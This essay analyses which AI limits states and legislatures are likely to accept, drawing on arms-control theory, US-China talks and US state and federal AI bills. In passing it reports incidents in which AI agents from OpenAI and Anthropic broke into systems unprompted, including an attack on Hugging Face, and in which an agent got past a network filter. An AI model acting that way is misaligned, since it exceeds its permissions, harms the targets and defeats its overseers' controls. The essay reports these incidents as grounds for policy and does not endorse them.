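Scharre and Lamberth sort the factors that affect whether arms control succeeds into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how a weapon's military value compares with its horribleness, a term that covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing and danger to political stability. A state has to weigh keeping the weapon against denying it to its enemies. Feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether states can obey it and check that others do, and how many countries have to take part. A limit is most likely to succeed when both are high. The ban on blinding lasers did well on both, but the submarine rules failed on feasibility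 because crews could not follow them in practice.

All three accounts treat military value as the most important obstacle or close to it, and all three give some weight to public disapproval, although Crootof calls it "far from decisive". They differ more on disruptive weapons: Watts finds that attempts to suppress them nearly always fail, while Scharre and Lamberth count fear of disruption as a reason why states seek limits. These views are compatible, because some states may want a limit that others won't accept. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers limited their own battleships and avoided an expensive arms race, whereas the crossbow ban was meant to protect the nobility by restricting everyone else.

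Watts's criteria concern the weapon, which negotiators can seldom change, but Crootof, Scharre and Lamberth add features of the agreement that negotiators can change, such as its clarity and membership. This matters for AI because states may accept limits on a narrow use even if regulating the technology as a whole looks hopeless.

### Autonomous weapons and frontier AI

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his criteria to these weapons and found signs of both tolerance of regulation and resistance to it. On balance, he thought states were unlikely to agree soon on a ban or on a specific treaty that enough of them would ratify, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. States had not agreed on such a treaty by the end of 2025.

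Uncertainty about effectiveness favours an early ban less for autonomous weapons than it did for blinding lasers, which armies had not tested in combat either. Armies could give up blinding people and keep their other lasers, but autonomy could improve aircraft, ships, drones and missiles, so a general ban would mean giving up advantages that nobody could yet estimate. The table applies Watts's criteria to autonomous weapons and to frontier AI as it stands in late 2026.

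| Criterion | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Resistant: they can keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links | Resistant: it helps with hacking, intelligence and economic growth, if its owner can control it |
| Novelty | Mixed: warships have long had guns that fire at missiles automatically, but machines that choose human targets are newer | Mixed: it has no clear military ancestor, and officials cannot yet judge what it will do |
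| Deployment | Mixed: common in missile defence, less so in attack | Resistant for use, which is already widespread; less so for training, which few companies do at the frontier |
| Medical compatibility | Resistant: surgeons know how to treat wounds from bullets and explosives | Needs a substitute |
| Disruptiveness | Resistant: a country with few soldiers could field a large force | Resistant: a lead could change the balance of power |
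| Notoriety | Tolerant: campaigners have made "killer robots" widely known | Mixed: many people fear it and use it daily |

Medical compatibility works as a criterion for weapons because armies tolerate injuries that their doctors already know how to treat. AI doesn't cause a particular kind of wound, so the equivalent criterion is whether existing institutions can repair the damage. They can usually restore deleted files and fix software flaws, but they have no ready remedy for a new pathogen.

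By this standard, states should accept limits on AI help with biological weapons more readily than limits on AI hacking. Effectiveness supports the same conclusion, since governments find hacking useful and have mostly given up on germ warfare. A treaty already bans biological weapons, and Crootof counts an existing treaty as a favourable factor. An agreement to keep AI from helping people build these weapons would extend a promise most states have already made.

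A technology that its owner may fail to control is less effective in Watts's sense, because the purpose of a weapon is to impose its owner's will on an enemy. Gas that drifts back over friendly troops has this defect, and so do AI agents that attack a company without being told to. But soldiers could tell when the wind changed, while OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A government afraid of falling behind may also think a system it can usually control is worth the risk.

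Governments may respond to the risk of losing control of AI as they have responded to the risk of nuclear war. Watts observes that even the prospect of human annihilation has not persuaded nuclear states to accept specific law-of-war limits on using nuclear weapons. Instead, they tightened their own command over them. States may therefore accept rules that keep people in charge of AI well before they accept limits on building it. More frequent and more visible failures could change that, because an unreliable system would be worth less to its owner.

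Watts's account is too gloomy in one respect, because it covers only the law of war. The nuclear states that refused limits on using their nuclear weapons did accept limits on the number of their missiles and on the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Those agreements depended heavily on each side's ability to check what the other was doing.

### Silos, fermenters and training clusters

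In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, Daley (2026) borrows two concepts from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Their 2023 study explains why some technologies are harder to inspect than others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people make it, where they put it, and how quickly they could convert it between the two uses. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector may learn about things the agreement doesn't cover.

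| | Few, separate uses | Many uses throughout the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and tanks: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | Nuclear materials: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern satellites and biotechnology: almost no agreements |

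The main exception in the last group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing system of inspection.

Missiles and space rockets are particularly good evidence because they became easier to tell apart while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still took off from open pads. The two countries then agreed on limits without on-site inspections.

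Anti-satellite weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the US space shuttle on the list of weapons. US-Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The difficulty of telling weapons from peaceful spacecraft helps to explain why the two countries could agree about missiles in 1979 and not about satellites, though changes in their relations also played a part.

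Daley compares three objects an inspector might have to examine. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian purpose, so a satellite photograph reveals most of what a treaty requires. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and it may stand among trade secrets unrelated to weapons. A training cluster, meaning thousands of connected AI chips, resembles both. Its building and power supply are about as visible as a silo, but nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a commercial chatbot or working for an intelligence agency.

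### Three inspections or seven

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to be confident that its rival is complying can also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if one side can be reassured by no more access than the other can safely give.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a level of inspection for a ban on all nuclear tests. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from a natural tremor, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the sites. The Soviets worried that the inspectors would spy.

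Scientists could not settle the choice between three and seven inspections a year, because it depended on how much risk of cheating each government would accept. If Soviet territory had 50 unexplained tremors in a year and five were secret tests, inspectors who chose sites at random would have about a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test in three visits and a 55 per cent chance in seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither number of visits would guarantee finding a test.

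Opponents of a ban could also exploit the uncertainty. An underground explosion in a very large cavity produces a weaker signal, which might have let a state hide a test. The method was difficult, and experts disagreed about how well it would work. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the dispute, says opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheating state and treated any chance of success as enough reason to reject the treaty. The treaty signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

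### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley tests these ideas on a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other side monitor it. The agreement's purpose would be to give each side some warning of what the other was building, and it would set no limit on capability.

Developers, cloud providers and the owners of large clusters would have to keep records that reveal any tampering. A technical body run by both countries would compare the records with lists of chips, and could ask to visit a site if the figures didn't match. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what would happen after one.

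| What monitors need to observe | Why they need it | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The number and location of chips | To find undeclared clusters | How quickly the country could mobilise computing power, and which sites do national-security work |
| Connections and network traffic between chips | To recognise one run spread over several sites | Bottlenecks that an enemy could attack |
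| How heavily the chips are working, and when | To estimate the size of each run | The pace of a developer's experiments and the reliability of its equipment |
| Some facts about the work itself | To tell one large run from several small ones | How the developer trains its models |

The last row is the most sensitive, and monitors could not easily do without it. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a data centre runs 20,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed for 200 days, performing about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. This could be one illegal run or two legal runs of 8.5 × 10²⁵ each. Chip counts and electricity bills would be the same in both cases, so monitors would have to learn something about what the chips were computing.

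Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. Software that is better at detecting a hidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from harmless records. Suppose American analysts need at least six usage reports a year to detect an undeclared run, and China is willing to provide up to eight. The two sides can settle on seven. New software then lets the analysts detect a run from only four reports, but it also lets them infer China's military plans from the same four. China will now provide no more than three, so the two sides can no longer agree.

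Domestic politics can make this worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. The monitored state also has to consider that its rival may store today's records and analyse them later with much better systems.

The outcome Daley describes is possible but not inevitable. In the example, agreement fails only because the software reduces what China will tolerate by more than it reduces what the analysts need. Better satellites helped the superpowers limit missiles because a photograph of a silo reveals little else. The danger is greater for training clusters because the same chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence and the armed forces.

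Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the relevant fact, such as whether a training run stayed below the threshold, from everything else, and let the inspected country check what information leaves the site. Cryptography might let chips prove that fact without revealing how the training worked. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would withstand a hostile state. It also cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining the result with information from other sources.

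He also recommends that experts from both countries test monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, and the later treaty banning all nuclear tests adopted much of their work. AI is changing too quickly for that timetable, and efficiency gains would force negotiators to keep revising the threshold. Detection must also be fast, because finding a hidden run after its developer has copied the weights gives no warning.

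Monitoring cannot help if one side doesn't want to warn the other. A country that expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly gains from secrecy, so only its rival would want the agreement. Daley thinks a deal is most plausible when neither country can be sure a lead will last.

### How far the US-China dialogue has gone

The two countries' actual talks are much less ambitious than Daley's imaginary agreement. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the trade negotiations of September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it.

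Later that month both governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical, though the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The statements also commit the two sides to exchanging views on risks and benefits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side must share.

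The channel's usefulness will depend largely on which incidents it covers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test if it crossed the border, but probably not Chan's. Triolo adds that each government first needs domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 would not be enough, since it covers a loss of control only if somebody is hurt.

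In November, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet). United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two countries had set the next round of talks for November 27.

Before that date, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua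 reported only Xi's more general remark that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not describe them or say when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

By Scharre and Lamberth's standards, the promise about military decisions is desirable but not yet very feasible. It involves only two countries, and neither has an obvious interest in letting software start a war. But the leaders did not define a major operation or say how much a person must do to count as involved. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is arguably involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come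 to rely on such recommendations. Outsiders could not easily check compliance either, because it may depend on the software and how officers use it.

The incident channel and the military promise both concern behaviour, so neither requires inspectors to see how a model works or what a data centre is training. That makes them easier to accept than a duty to declare training runs, but it also means that a government may learn of a violation only after the damage is done. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

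### Whether the criteria only fit the past

One objection to Watts's theory is that he drew his criteria from the cases they explain. With six criteria, one of which has a mixed record, he can account for almost any outcome. When states ban a weapon, he can call it ineffective. Landmines were effective and common, so he treats their bans as evidence that notoriety matters. He treats poison, which was disruptive, as an exception because it disrupted politics more than warfare. Hindsight is especially likely to distort judgements of effectiveness, because armies that have given up a weapon stop looking for better ways to use it.

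Watts concedes much of this. He doesn't expect any theory to fit such a long and varied record perfectly. He offers the criteria as a starting point for deciding where diplomatic effort might succeed, and they can be useful for that even if they often fail.

A better reply is that Watts made his forecast about autonomous weapons before anyone knew the outcome, and it held for at least nine years. This is still weak support, because arms control is the exception among states, as Scharre and Lamberth note, so anyone who always predicts failure will usually be right. How missiles and satellites fared over time is stronger evidence for distinguishability, though it doesn't bear on notoriety or medical compatibility.

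Predicting which limits on AI states will accept first would be a more informative test, because the theory can't have been fitted to outcomes that haven't happened yet. Together, the criteria imply that the United States and China will agree to report accidents before they let each other monitor training clusters, and that they will restrict AI help with biological weapons before they restrict AI hacking. If they instead accept mutual monitoring but refuse to report accidents, the theory will have failed this test.

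## Domestic support for AI rules and resistance to them

An agreement between governments still has to win support at home, and so does any ordinary law on AI. Political viability is the chance that a government will adopt a rule, keep it and enforce it. It is separate from whether the rule is workable and from whether it is a good idea. It is the product of three other chances:

political viability = P(adoption) × P(survival, once adopted) × P(enforcement, if it survives)

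Suppose a bill has a 50 per cent chance of adoption, an 80 per cent chance of then surviving and a 50 per cent chance of enforcement after that. Its viability, the chance of all three, is 20 per cent. If its sponsors gave up most of the penalties to win votes, the chance of adoption might rise to 90 per cent while the chance of enforcement fell to 20 per cent, which would reduce its viability to about 14 per cent. Colorado's 2024 AI statute was adopted but did not survive, since the state replaced it before it took effect.

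### Two California bills

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The account of SB 1047's penalties comes from thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*.

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
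|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and some retrained versions | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Before training | Secure the model, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol | No equivalent |
| At release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a report on the model |
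| Standard of conduct | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Penalties | Fines if a lack of reasonable care led to critical harm, otherwise court orders | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Cloud providers | Check customers who rent enough computing to train a covered model | No equivalent |
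| Updating the scope | A state agency, with a new board's approval | The legislature, on a state department's advice |

SB 1047 divided politicians and the industry. The Assembly passed it 49 to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Elon Musk supported the bill, while the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticised it. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by technology companies, and *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) names OpenAI among the opponents.

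In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But SB 53, which he later signed, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, exempts small companies from most duties, and takes no more account of the setting. Scope therefore poorly explains why he vetoed one bill and signed the other, even though he gave it the most space.

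Judging by the text of the bills, the most plausible reason SB 1047 and SB 53 had different outcomes is that SB 1047 combined liability with duties before release. SB 53 dropped the duties before training, the ban on risky releases and the standard of reasonable care. A court could have found a developer careless under SB 1047, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to keep promises they wrote themselves. Disclosure doesn't explain the different outcomes, because both bills required developers to publish their safety protocols.

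SB 53 also became weaker in the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Wiener dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's yearly revenue. The committee had already approved the stronger version by 10 votes to 0, so its members didn't need these concessions to support the bill. Two trade groups still opposed the weaker bill and three wanted further changes, though some may not have had time to reconsider.

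One of the concessions, a narrower definition of an incident, mattered within a year. SB 1047 would have counted events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm as incidents, including a critical failure of a developer's controls. SB 53 also had a wider definition originally, but Wiener narrowed several categories to events that actually cause harm. This change is much of the reason the attack on Hugging Face fits the law so badly.

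Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 cannot prove which clause led Newsom to veto the first and sign the second, because many clauses changed at once and so did the politics. After the veto, Newsom appointed experts to advise on frontier models. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that it may have encouraged Wiener to go ahead with SB 53. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified approval, supported SB 53. Newsom could also present himself as filling a gap left by Congress. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called the law a blueprint for other states. Given these political changes, he might have signed SB 53 even if it had still required audits.

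### The same test in other states

| Bill | Strongest duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Governor obtained a rewrite |
| RAISE Act, final version | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025 |
| Utah's HB 286 | Publish safety and child-protection plans | Died in the state senate in 2026 |
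| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audits | Signed in July 2026 |

New York's experience supports the explanation drawn from California. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

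A bill that requires audits can pass. Illinois adopted an audit requirement ten months after Wiener dropped his in September 2025. Either opposition to audits had weakened by then, or Wiener had conceded more than he needed to.

A bill can also fail without containing a strict clause. Utah's HB 286 used SB 53's thresholds and relied mainly on published plans and incident reports, although it would have let whistleblowers sue. A state house committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House sent the state senate's majority leader a letter calling the bill "unfixable", and it never passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah's legislature and governor are Republican, so a Republican White House had more influence there than it would have had in California. In Connecticut, by contrast, Democratic governor Ned Lamont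 signed a broad AI law that a leading technology trade group had asked him to veto.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law, to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Later attempts relied mostly on the executive branch.

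| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a Justice Department group to sue states and withholding some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws | State laws remain in force |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | No statute |
| June 2026 | Draft House bill with a three-year freeze on state laws | A narrower bill followed |
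| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, which would block state rules on developers in three areas | One sponsor is rewriting it |

The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law without Congress. EPIC is right that an executive order alone cannot do so, but the threat of a lawsuit can still change what a state does. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado rewrote its AI statute before any court had ruled on pending suits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. The letter to Utah had no legal force.

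Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the three-year freeze on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. One of them, Doug Fiefia, the Republican author of Utah's bill, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

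Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand, which she calls "floor preemption". If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but no state could allow 30 days. A state law that required audits but allowed slower reports would be harder to compare with the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps to build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

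The industry argues for a single national rule on the grounds that companies cannot easily follow fifty different ones. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, says that small businesses suffer most. That objection is fair for state rules on hiring software or age checks but weak for laws like SB 53, which largely exempt small businesses. CCIA also estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its own economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

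The elections of November 2026 made broad federal preemption of state AI laws less likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Democrats also gained six governorships and full control of six more states. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so Democrats can block the Republicans' version of preemption more easily than they can pass their own.

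### Voters, money and investment

Most Americans say they want AI regulated, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In 2025 Gallup asked people whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, or to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose to keep the rules and 9 per cent chose faster development. This is a better question than whether AI should be safe because it mentions a drawback of regulation, although respondents didn't have to live with that drawback.

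Polling on SB 1047 showed how much wording can change an answer. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce described the bill as creating a new agency and said it could impose enormous fines on small start-ups, and more voters opposed it than supported it. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described the bill as requiring safety tests and found large majorities in favour. The chamber's question was particularly misleading, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train or $10 million to retrain.

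Politicians also need to know how much weight voters give an issue when they choose a candidate, which is called its salience. For years people favoured AI rules but voted on other issues. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This is strong evidence that AI now matters in elections, but the result combines two issues. It counts voters angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills together with voters afraid of engineered pandemics, and a law that one group wants may do nothing about the other's concern.

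AI companies and their critics both spend heavily on campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national framework instead of state rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. These totals indicate how much donors care about AI rules but don't measure how many votes the money changed. Supporting AI rules didn't stop Fiefia from beating a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, four months after the White House attacked his bill, though many factors affect a single local race.

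Competition with China makes American politicians resist some AI rules and support others. President Trump opposes limits that might slow American companies, and opponents of safety laws often make the same argument. But rivalry with China is also the main reason for controls on chip exports. Support for those controls grew in November, and the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Rules aimed at a rival can therefore win political support even when rules that bind domestic companies cannot.

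Dependence on AI investment has a similarly mixed effect. Newsom noted in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and no governor wants to be blamed for driving them away. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days of its chief executive's resignation, which shows how exposed investors are to bad news about AI. But investment also creates opponents among voters who live near data centres, and many of the candidates who won in November had promised to do something about data centres.

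### Whether incidents lead to rules

People who expect AI regulation often assume that a serious incident will lead to it. In his classic 1984 account, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. In 1937, for example, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 Americans. Congress passed a new drug safety law the following June, based on a bill that had been stalled there since 1933.

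The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public in the summer of 2026. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

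Some of what looks like a response to the Hugging Face attack had begun earlier. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 five days before the attack. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into the breach is more clearly a response to it, but an inquiry does not itself impose rules.

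The White House responded on 29 September with a one-page accord, which six companies signed. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of the board review the results. Trump described this as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

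On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and what the federal government should do about them. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). Its charter reportedly includes the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Trahan objected that Congress had not authorised the force.

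The companies agreed to deadlines for the accord when they met officials again on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. If they meet these deadlines, auditors will start work about a year before Illinois can require any.

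The accord still has no penalty for a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor. After the veto of SB 1047, Senator Wiener's office warned that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". SB 53 has since made them slightly more enforceable by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California could seek a fine if a company falsely claimed that its controls against such a risk met the accord, but it could do nothing if the company openly withdrew.

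Nearly five months after the attack, the incidents had produced no binding federal safety rule. This is weak evidence against the claim that incidents lead to regulation, because nobody died and Congress spent much of the autumn campaigning. Kingdon's account suggests the policy window may still be open, since Trahan's rewritten bill would expand incident reporting and a more sympathetic Congress meets in January. If that Congress passes nothing in 2027, despite the bill and a public that votes on AI, the claim will look much weaker, at least for incidents without victims.

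### Why companies ask for rules

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Anthropic supported SB 53, but in February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

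The companies may be sincerely worried but unable to act alone. Suppose two developers would each rather slow down together than race, but each would lose customers and staff by slowing down alone. Both will race, even if both think it dangerous, and both may want a law that binds the other. On this view, Anthropic acted consistently when it gave up a promise that would have made it fall behind without stopping anyone else, and when it asked for rules that apply to everyone.

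The companies have also accepted delays to their own work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In late September it paused most work with its most capable models after an agent got past a network filter, and it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses were short, and fear of lawsuits might also explain them.

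Companies may also support rules in order to shape them. SB 53 gives this reading some support, because the legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires what a company already does adds little burden, and may satisfy a public that would otherwise demand more. OpenAI's preference for national rules could also serve its interests if those rules displaced Illinois's audits.

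Large companies are often accused of wanting regulation to keep out small rivals. The accusation fits SB 53 poorly, because the law exempts small rivals from nearly all of the expensive duties. It would fit a licensing system better, since a start-up would have to pay for an application before it had any revenue.

Both motives can operate in the same company, so legislators learn more from which clauses it will accept than from trying to work out which motive is stronger. A developer that supports audits by someone it cannot choose, fines in proportion to its revenue, and federal minimum standards that leave stricter state laws in force is accepting constraints that a merely self-interested company would resist. When a company supports national rules only if they replace state ones, legislators should compare the protections in its proposal with those in the state laws it would escape.
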